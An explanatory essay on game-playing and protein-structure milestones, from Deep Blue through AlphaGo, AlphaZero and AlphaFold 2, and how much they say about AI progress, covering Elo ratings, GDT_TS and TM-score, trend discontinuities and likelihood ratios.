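# Milestone results in game-playing and protein-structure prediction as evidence about AI progress

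## What a milestone result is and how it is measured

A milestone result in artificial intelligence is a publicly reported performance that passes a threshold people had considered significant. The best-known examples come from games and biology. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. People often treat these results as signs of how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

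Games and protein-structure prediction have supplied so many AI milestones partly because results in both are easy to measure. A game has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and researchers can compare a program with thousands of ranked human players. In protein prediction, they can calculate how far a predicted structure differs from one measured in a laboratory. The same features also make training easier. A game program can practise against copies of itself (self-play) for as long as its developers will pay for the computers. Protein modellers could learn from a public archive, which took decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money to fill, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues point out in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Milestones therefore cluster where AI is easiest to score and, for much the same reasons, easiest to train, so a result in Go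 is not enough by itself to support conclusions about AI in medicine or office work.

### Elo ratings

Chess players, and most people who build game programs, measure strength in Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. On this scale the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts one, a draw half and a loss nothing. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score, in the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives it, is

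E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. If E is 0.75, the power of ten must equal one third, so Ra − Rb is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and these odds give an expected score of about 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant that is 40 for newcomers and 10 for established top players.

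Only differences between ratings are meaningful. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, describes the scale in its regulations as arbitrary, and a rating is valid only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Chess programs mostly play other programs, so a program rated 3,400 on a computer list and a grandmaster rated 2,850 on FIDE's list are not measured on quite the same scale, although the program would clearly win. The rating formula also errs in different directions in the two pools. Berg analysed about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found that the weaker side did somewhat better than the formula predicts, especially when the rating gap was large. In nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2,900, the weaker side did worse than predicted.

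The rating scale for human players has also drifted. Milvang had found that results from 2010 to 2014 no longer matched FIDE's conversion table, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower part of the scale to restore the fit. This raised a rating of 1,500 to 1,700, so a chart of ratings across that date would show a jump for club players even if their play had not improved.

Short matches are a bigger problem for the cases that made headlines. A six-game match that ends 3½–2½ implies that the winner is about 58 points stronger. If one of the winner's victories had been a defeat, the formula would put the other side ahead by the same amount. A clean sweep sets no upper limit on the difference, so the formula yields no figure and FIDE's table enters a notional 800 points.

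### Scores for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its structure is the arrangement of its atoms in that shape. The order of the amino acids determines the structure, which the protein needs to function in the cell. Biologists spent half a century trying to predict structure from the order of amino acids because that order is cheap to read, while measuring a structure in a laboratory is slow and sometimes fails.

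The usual score for a predicted protein structure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It is the main measure in CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Software shifts and rotates the predicted chain to fit the measured one as closely as possible. It then checks one carbon atom in each residue (a single amino acid in the chain). It calculates what percentage of these atoms lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom) of their measured positions, then within 2, 4 and 8. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the atoms lie within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

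Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 contest, give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 is close to random. Around 50 the overall course of the chain is right, around 70 the local shape is right as well, and above 80 more and more of the details are right. Above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. However, a prediction that scores 97 may not be nearer to the real protein than one that scores 95, because the laboratory structure has errors of its own. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* raises this problem about the whole method. For the most difficult targets in the seventh contest, assessors used GDT_TS to make a shortlist and then ranked the models by looking at them, according to the contest report, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*.

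GDT_TS has a flaw that matters when one compares proteins of different sizes. Zhang and Skolnick (2004), in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, showed that a score of 40 can reflect real similarity in a chain of 400 residues and mean almost nothing in a chain of 40, where two unrelated structures often score that high by chance. The fixed cutoffs are also crude, since an error of 4.1 ångströms counts exactly the same as one of 7.9. Their alternative, the TM-score, gives every residue partial credit according to its distance d from the measured position:

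TM-score = (1 / L) × the sum over residues of 1 / (1 + (d / d0)²)

L is the length of the measured protein, and the software overlays the structures to make the total as large as possible. The distance d0 grows with the length of the protein, from about 2.3 ångströms at 50 residues to 6.4 at 300, so a residue 2.3 ångströms out of place gets half credit in the short protein and nearly nine tenths in the long one. The score runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated structures average about 0.17 whatever their length. Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, found that pairs scoring above 0.5 mostly share the same overall fold, and that it would take about 1.8 million comparisons of random pairs to reach 0.5 once by chance.

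### Jumps measured in years

The earlier trend shows whether a score of 82 or a rating of 3,400 was surprising or expected that year. A discontinuity is a jump above that trend, conveniently measured in years of past progress. In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts calculates this by dividing the progress since the last record by the past yearly rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed.

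Suppose the best chess program was rated 3,000 two years ago and the top rating has been rising by 50 points a year. On that trend, the best program today would be rated 3,100. If a new program is rated 3,350, it is 250 points above the trend, a jump equal to five years of progress at the usual rate. Had ratings been rising by only 10 points a year, a program 250 points above the trend would have been 25 years early. The size of a jump in years therefore depends on how slow earlier progress was as well as on how strong the new program is.

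AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly leaves an established trend, because a new point that misses a line through sparse or erratic data is unsurprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events across 37 technological trends that robustly passed the hundred-year threshold.

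How large an advance appears depends on which measure is plotted. Grace's example is the first transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858. For a message of 140 characters, it was far faster than the fastest ship. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but it finds no clear advance in explosive power per dollar, on evidence the group admits is weak.

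The size of a jump depends just as much on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, far larger than anything before it, was about 400 years early if ship sizes are assumed to have grown exponentially. AI Impacts also fitted a steeper curve, a hyperbola, which matched the earlier data better and made the ship only 11 to 13 years early. In *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study of such histories, a straight-line forecast likewise produced about four jumps in a series that plainly followed a curve.

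Metrics with a threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when the record speed for the crossing jumped to about four times that of the best liner. "Has beaten the world champion" is also a threshold metric. Suppose a program improves by 50 Elo points a year while the champion stays the same. Its expected score rises smoothly from 24% to 76% over eight years, but newspapers report a sudden breakthrough when it wins the match.

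### How far a result should move an opinion

Even a real jump may be weak evidence on the question a reader cares about. Statisticians express the weight of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one view is true divided by its probability if the rival view is true. The odds after seeing the result should equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If a result is 80% likely when AI progress is fast and 40% likely when it is slow, the ratio is 2, and the odds of fast progress double. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of fast progress at 67%, while someone who started at odds of one to four would move to one to two, or 33%, and could reasonably remain a sceptic.

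A result that was likely on both views is weak evidence for either, however impressive it is. If its probability was 90% on one view and 85% on the other, the ratio is 1.06 and the odds barely change. Selective publicity makes many results weak evidence in this way. For example, developers might attempt twenty different challenges, each with a 20% chance of success if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A single attempt that was announced in advance and succeeded would double the odds that progress is fast. But the news that at least one of the twenty succeeded would be 99% likely if progress is fast and 88% likely if it is slow, a ratio of only about 1.1. A reader who hears about the win but not the other nineteen attempts will easily mistake this weak evidence for strong evidence.

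Lupas and colleagues describe how assessors looked for stronger evidence during the 2020 CASP contest. An anonymous group, later revealed to be AlphaFold 2, submitted predictions so accurate that one assessor thought it must be either close to solving the problem or cheating. Either explanation would account for high scores, so the assessors added a protein whose structure Lupas's own team had failed to work out for almost a decade, despite having the X-ray data. The answer could not have leaked because nobody had it. AlphaFold 2's predicted structure was accurate enough for the team to interpret the data, which was likely if the method worked and close to impossible if it did not.

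The ratio also depends on which view is being tested. Victory in a board game might be twice as likely if game programs are improving fast as if they are not, but only slightly more likely if AI will soon do most office work than if it won't. The type of system affects which views a result bears on. Developers build and train a specialised model, such as AlphaGo or AlphaFold, for a single domain. A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, learns from broad data and serves many tasks. A specialised model's success at Go is evidence about Go and about the training method, which other teams may or may not manage to apply in other domains. When a general-purpose model does well at a game without special training for it, the result is also some evidence about its other abilities. The distinction can be unclear, because developers can train a general-purpose model heavily on one kind of task,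 and because much of the skill may come from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retries.

Five questions, then, apply to every case from Deep Blue onwards:

1. What did the test measure? A match result, a rating and an average over a hundred proteins support different claims.
2. Against what trend? The answer should include the years before the result and the reason for choosing that line through them.
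3. With what resources? These include money, staff, training data and compute, meaning the number of calculations that went into training or running the system. A record may owe more to a larger budget than to a better idea.
4. Under what conditions? Time limits, the number of games, the opponent's chance to study the program beforehand and the harness can each change the outcome.
5. How general was the system? It may have learned one game, or the same model may have had a thousand other uses on the same day.

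## Chess: Deep Blue and fifty years of steady improvement

Computer scientists chose chess as a test of machine intelligence before any computer could play a full game. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave the reasons in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that chess has exact rules and an exact goal, that it is difficult but not hopelessly so, and that its separate moves suit a digital machine. He added that because people generally believed good chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Shannon conceded that a chess program might have no practical use, but he hoped it would be a "wedge" into similar but harder problems, including circuit design, telephone routing, algebra, logical deduction, translation and military decisions.

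Alan Turing's *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) considers two ways to start building machines that could eventually compete with people in every intellectual field. One is to begin with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other is to give a machine good sense organs and teach it to understand English. Turing also wrote a chess program and worked out its moves with pencil and paper. By 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, were treating such programs as a sign of progress towards general intelligent mechanisms. Newell and Simon also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

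### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Shannon's paper also contains the basic plan that Deep Blue followed 47 years later. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop searching after a few moves and estimate which side is ahead. Shannon's sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total.

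The program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move that scores +1, even if one of the others would win against a careless opponent. A program can improve by looking further ahead or by evaluating positions more accurately, and IBM's team worked on both.

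Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane built Deep Blue around a special-purpose chip, which took more than three years to design and could generate moves, evaluate positions and run a search on its own. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips attached to a 30-node supercomputer. At full speed they would have searched about a billion positions a second, but the actual average was about 200 million because it is hard to divide one search among hundreds of processors without some of them waiting or repeating work.

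Hsu describes speed as important but secondary. The team tried to put every rule of evaluation from the chess books onto the chip and added rules to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. They set most of the weights by hand.

### The two matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game but won the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine for a rematch in New York in May 1997. After five games, each side had one win, with three draws. Deep Blue won the sixth game and took the match 3½–2½. It was the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer (Internet Chess Club, 2025).

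The match was very close. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed he could have drawn, as Rare Pike's *Chess and Computers* recounts. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. The conditions also favoured IBM, because its team could study games from Kasparov's whole career, while he had seen none by the upgraded machine. IBM then retired Deep Blue without a rematch.

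### The trend behind the headline

The longest consistent record of computer chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament time limits. Its list covers 155,019 games by 397 computers, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the list begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a home chess computer rated 1,631 Elo. By 2006 the top rating had reached 2,902, an average gain of about 58 points a year.

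AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) fits a straight line to the Swedish ranking of chess programs and reports no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The year of Kasparov's defeat does not stand out. However, the list ranks programs on ordinary computers and never included Deep Blue, so its smooth trend cannot by itself show that Deep Blue was not a discontinuity.

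Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, which implies a rating about 120 Elo points below his, and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997, which implies a rating about 58 points above his. That is a gain of nearly 180 points in 15 months, compared with about 70 at the usual pace. By this estimate the upgraded Deep Blue was a little under two years ahead of the trend, but with only six games per match, the estimate could be far off in either direction.

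Deep Blue was much further ahead of programs for home computers. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2,795, so Deep Blue's match result corresponds to about 2,850. In a survey of AI trends, the blogger srconstantin puts the programs of the late 1990s at around 2,400. That 450-point gap equals nearly eight years of progress at the Swedish rate. IBM had in effect paid for hardware that home users would not have for years, but even this lead is shorter than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial.

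### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts found one smaller irregularity, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from an older version, Rybka 2.3.1, at the same time as the association moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz machine with a four-core processor and eight times the memory.

srconstantin attributes the jump to hardware and names the older Rybka as the program responsible. The evidence that AI Impacts cites points to a mixture. Two other rating lists jumped when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, although neither had changed its hardware, so the new program really was much stronger. But the average program on the Swedish list also gained 120 points at the changeover, and the new machines are the obvious explanation for that. The Swedish jump was larger than the jumps on the other lists by roughly the same amount.

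At 50 to 60 points a year, a jump equal to four years of progress is 200 to 240 points. Hardware accounts for 120 of those points, which leaves about two years of progress. The hardware gain was also less sudden than it looked on the chart. The Athlon dated from around 2000 and the newer processor from 2007, so the association had added several years of ordinary improvement in computers to its list in one update.

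More recently, ratings have levelled off. The top program was rated 3,558 in July 2020, and Adrien (2024) reports a rating of 3,586 for the program Stockfish in November 2024. This may reflect the rating scale as much as the programs, since the strongest programs draw most of their games with each other, which keeps their ratings close together.

### When machines passed the best human

AI Impacts' study of the Swedish list describes 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which AI Impacts published a few months later, is more careful. It points out that beating Kasparov in a match does not imply a higher rating than his.

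Deep Blue's victory in a six-game match does not settle whether it was a better player than Kasparov. If two equal players draw half of their games, each will win a six-game match 39% of the time. With a similar share of draws, a player rated 50 points lower than the opponent will still win about 21% of such matches, and a player rated 50 points higher will win about 59%. Deep Blue's victory was therefore less than three times as likely if it was 50 points stronger than Kasparov as if it was 50 points weaker.

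AI Impacts prefers 2006 as the year programs overtook the best human players. That year, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above both Kasparov's 2,851, the highest human rating until then, and Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2,882. The year is approximate because programs and humans were rated in separate pools, so a 51-point lead over Kasparov is weak evidence. By 2020 the best program was rated 676 points above Carlsen's record, which is more than any plausible error in matching the scales could explain.

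### Did the win predict progress elsewhere?

Much of the excitement in 1997 came from the old association between chess and general intelligence. Shannon's list of related problems gives a way to test that association. Computers were doing algebra, routing telephone calls and helping to design circuits well before they could beat a world chess champion, so progress in those fields did not depend on mastering chess. Machine translation was poor in 1997 and stayed unreliable for years. It improved greatly in the 2010s, when researchers trained neural networks on large collections of translated text, a method with almost nothing in common with Deep Blue's.

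Deep Blue could look ahead because the rules of chess specify exactly what each move does. Translation has no list of legal next steps and no equivalent of checkmate. Even within games, the method needs a manageable number of options. In a passage quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, observed that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves. A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves, so one move by each side gives more than 60,000 possibilities, compared with about 900 in chess, and Go programs built on the chess plan played badly. The evaluation function was also specific to chess. It consisted of knowledge about pawns, bishops and exposed kings that people had written down, so a team working on another subject would have had to start again with different experts.

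People who argued that chess requires thinking also assumed that a machine would have to play as people do. Simon had explained human mastery as highly selective search, in which a good player examines only a few promising lines. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, contrasts Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with Kasparov's two. A player who can examine only two positions a second needs something like judgement, but a computer can manage with far less of it. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed the steady progress in chess to faster hardware and straightforward optimisation of software, and said it had owed little to anything one could call artificial intelligence. Schaeffer gives more weight to better algorithms, but on neither account was Deep Blue a step towards a machine that could learn other tasks.

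The timing made the result even weaker evidence about AI progress. Since around 1990, specialists had predicted from chess ratings that a computer would beat Kasparov in the coming years. The win was therefore likely whether or not the rest of AI was advancing quickly.

### Returns to computing power

The chess record is much better evidence about how computing power affects playing strength. A program must be roughly six times faster to search one level deeper, where a level is one move by one side. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, played versions of his program Belle with different search depths against each other. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Steady rating gains therefore require speed to grow exponentially. Computers were getting faster by a roughly constant factor each year, which, along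 with better software, helps explain why ratings rose in nearly a straight line.

This steady improvement made some forecasts possible. In 1999 Hsu suggested that a redesigned chip searching about 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. Ordinary computers reached that level without any special chip, and by 2006 Rybka, running on a standard processor, was rated above every human player. IBM had needed a supercomputer and 480 custom chips for a performance that anyone with a home computer could get about nine years later.

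Some people would therefore reply that the match was informative after all, because it showed the growth in computing behind it. If computing power keeps multiplying, performance should eventually improve on every task where someone finds a way to turn calculation into skill. srconstantin argues similarly about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and values it mainly as a way to turn faster computers into better results on a wide class of problems. The reply is strong, because the same growth in computing later made it practical to train the large networks behind AlphaGo and GPT.

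But a trend in computing is not enough to predict which tasks will improve next. srconstantin, using data up to 2016, thought AI was most likely to become far superhuman at game-like problems and saw no clear sign that deep learning was improving language performance faster than the earlier trend. Within a few years, language models had become the most general AI systems anyone had built. Someone in 1997 with a perfect forecast of computer speeds would have had the same difficulty. Chess players knew roughly how many rating points a sixfold increase in speed was worth, but nobody had a comparable figure for most of the other problems on Shannon's list.

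## Go: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simpler than those of chess, yet the approach that beat Kasparov never produced a strong Go program, partly because Go has far more legal moves at each turn and its games last longer. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives a typical game length of about 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. Combined with the number of legal moves per turn, these lengths imply roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go.

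The bigger obstacle was evaluating positions. A chess program can count the pieces to get a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, all stones have the same value, and who is ahead depends on which groups will survive, which may not be clear for dozens of moves. Chess programmers could write their knowledge down as rules, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, reports that no scientist found rules that worked for Go.

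In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which got around the problem. The program plays many fast, partly random games from a position to the end, where the rules decide the winner. If White wins 60 of 100 such playouts, the position is probably good for White. The program then runs more playouts on the moves that have done well so far, so it searches promising lines more deeply. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs. They also beat top professionals, but only with a four-stone head start, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*.

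### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. A policy network estimates which moves are worth considering, and a value network estimates who is winning. DeepMind trained them in three stages.

In the first stage, the team trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The team also built a cruder predictor for the playouts. It was right only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds.

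In the second stage, the policy network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from specialising in beating the latest version. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. After one day of training on 50 GPUs, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

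The third stage produced the value network. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The errors on seen and new positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

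During a match, the search keeps three numbers for each move: the average result so far (Q), the number of visits (N) and the probability that the policy network gave the move (P). At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Move A has a probability of 40%, 99 visits and an average of 0.30, so its total is 0.304. Move B has a probability of 10%, one visit and an average of 0.27, so its total is 0.32. The search tries B next, although A has the better average. If B then does badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

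When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout and uses that average to update every move that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

The imitation network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a range of good moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single move. Self-play still helped, because a value network trained on its games gave better estimates.

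### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap, and it happened sooner than many specialists had expected. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, of which Fan won two. The Elo gap between them can't be estimated from a 5–0 score, but the combined score of 8–2 implies a gap of about 241 points.

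AlphaGo became famous in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. That score also implies an Elo gap of about 241 points, but one more win for Lee would have cut the estimate to 70. People remember the match chiefly for AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers found the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo had gone beyond imitating its training games. Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move led AlphaGo into mistakes.

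A newer version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017 and won them all. In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. It clinched the three-game match with wins on 23 and 25 May (吳, 2026, *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*), and the final score was 3–0.

AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins were much better evidence of its strength than its more publicized 3–0 win over Ke Jie. A player has a one in eight chance of beating an equal opponent 3–0. To have even a 5% chance of winning 60 games in a row, a program would need about a 95% chance of winning each one, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 Elo points.

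### AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs

The AlphaGo paper includes a tournament between programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | none | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | none | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 | none | 1,148 |
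| GnuGo | 1 | none | 431 |

The single-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, and won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four free moves. The comparison with human players is weaker. DeepMind fixed the scale by setting Fan Hui at 2,908, his rating among professionals, and his only games against any of the programs were the ten he played against AlphaGo.

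### Correcting for hardware, data and effort

On the eve of the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considered how much of that 961-point lead came from better methods. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, he called the result impressive but argued that people should discount it for three things that earlier Go programmers had lacked.

Brundage began with hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, at two seconds per move. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, its rating was 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone. The largest version, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, reached 3,168. Hardware alone had raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. In Brundage's view, comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone confuses the best anyone can do on a small budget with the best they can do on a huge one.

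However, the gain from hardware was very uneven. A second GPU added 557 points, more than half of the range, while going from two GPUs to 280 added only 430, or about 60 points per doubling. One GPU probably could not run both networks fast enough for the search, so the one-GPU result may understate what the method could do on modest equipment. With two GPUs, which was still modest hardware in 2016, AlphaGo was about 810 points above Crazy Stone.

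Brundage also pointed out that the tournament had left out the newest rivals. A Facebook program had climbed two or three ranks in a few months. The experimental program Zen19X reportedly used neural networks and had briefly reached a rank of about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, one rank above the version of Zen in the table. One rank is worth about 230 points on DeepMind's scale, so Zen19X may have been at about 2,120, roughly 60 points below AlphaGo with one GPU and 620 below AlphaGo with two.

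Brundage thought the large collection of KGS games might explain part of the result, but he had not checked what data earlier programs had used.

His third adjustment was for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, including specialists in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two. A large, well-funded team of experts should make progress, so its success is weaker evidence that the whole field is speeding up. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing program for Atari video games to Go.

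The size of the remaining jump depends on which versions are compared. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011 and was at 6 dan in DeepMind's table, a gain of about 230 points in four years, or 58 a year. At that pace, the 961-point lead of the eight-GPU version equals about 17 years of progress. The two-GPU version was about 11 years ahead of Zen19X, and the one-GPU version about one year ahead. Two ranks from an online server are a poor basis for a trend, and Go programs had improved much faster in the years just before 2011. Using that faster rate would shrink all three figures. Brundage judged that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

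No one can settle the figure exactly, partly because no one ran the tests Brundage wanted, with Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster like AlphaGo's, or the Facebook program and AlphaGo on identical machines. Even those tests would not fully separate the effects of hardware and method, because each depends on the other. Without either network, AlphaGo's search had a rating of only 1,457 on the 48-CPU machine, well below Crazy Stone. The GPUs were valuable because AlphaGo had networks to run on them, while the older programs had no use for a GPU. There is also no set rate for converting extra staff or training games into Elo points.

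Part of AlphaGo's gain remains after correcting for hardware. On the same machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,416 with only the policy network and playouts, and 2,890 with the value network added. The value network therefore added 474 points, about half of the single-machine lead over Crazy Stone, by solving the evaluation problem that had held Go programs back.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself, without data from human games. It used one network to propose moves and evaluate positions, and it dropped AlphaGo's playouts.

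For each move in a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. The search looks ahead and the network alone does not, so the search usually finds better moves. Training then adjusted the network to agree with the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent 40% of its visits on it, training pushed the 10% towards 40%. The quantity to minimise was

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

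The first term is the error in predicting the winner, where v is the network's forecast and z the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the network's weights θ small, so that it does not simply memorise. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from.

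After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent had 48, so extra hardware during play cannot explain the result.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games against itself in three days. At 0.4 seconds per move and 150 moves per game, playing them one at a time would have taken about nine years, so DeepMind must have run more than 1,000 searches at once. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary for training, but generating its own games took a great deal of computing.

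Better network design also accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate test on fixed training data, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. To isolate the effect of human data, the team trained a network of the same design on KGS games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours.

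DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, over 29 million games, and rated it at 5,185. On the same scale Master had 4,858, the version that beat Lee had 3,739 and the version that beat Fan had 3,144. In a direct match AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The gap that gives an expected score of 0.89 is

400 × log10(89 / 11) ≈ 363 points

The two ratings differ by 327 points, which predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, close to the actual result. In a match that short, a true gap anywhere from about 260 to 470 points would fit the result. The comparison with people is much less certain, because AlphaGo Zero's rating depends on games between programs and no human took part in the tests.

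### AlphaZero: one method for three games

A Go board looks the same from every side, and a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears. Both facts suit the kind of network that AlphaGo used. Chess suits it less well, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A method that worked for Go might easily have failed at chess, so chess was a useful test of how general the method was.

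DeepMind ran that test with AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that did not exploit the symmetry of the Go board and that allowed for draws. It learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method and nearly all settings were the same for the three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the final results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. 5,000 TPUs generated the training games, and 16 newer TPUs updated the network.

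| Game | Training time | TPU-hours of self-play | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 45,000 | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | about 52 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 60,000 | Elmo | won 91.2% | about 400 |
| Go | 13 days | 1,560,000 | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | won 61% | about 78 |

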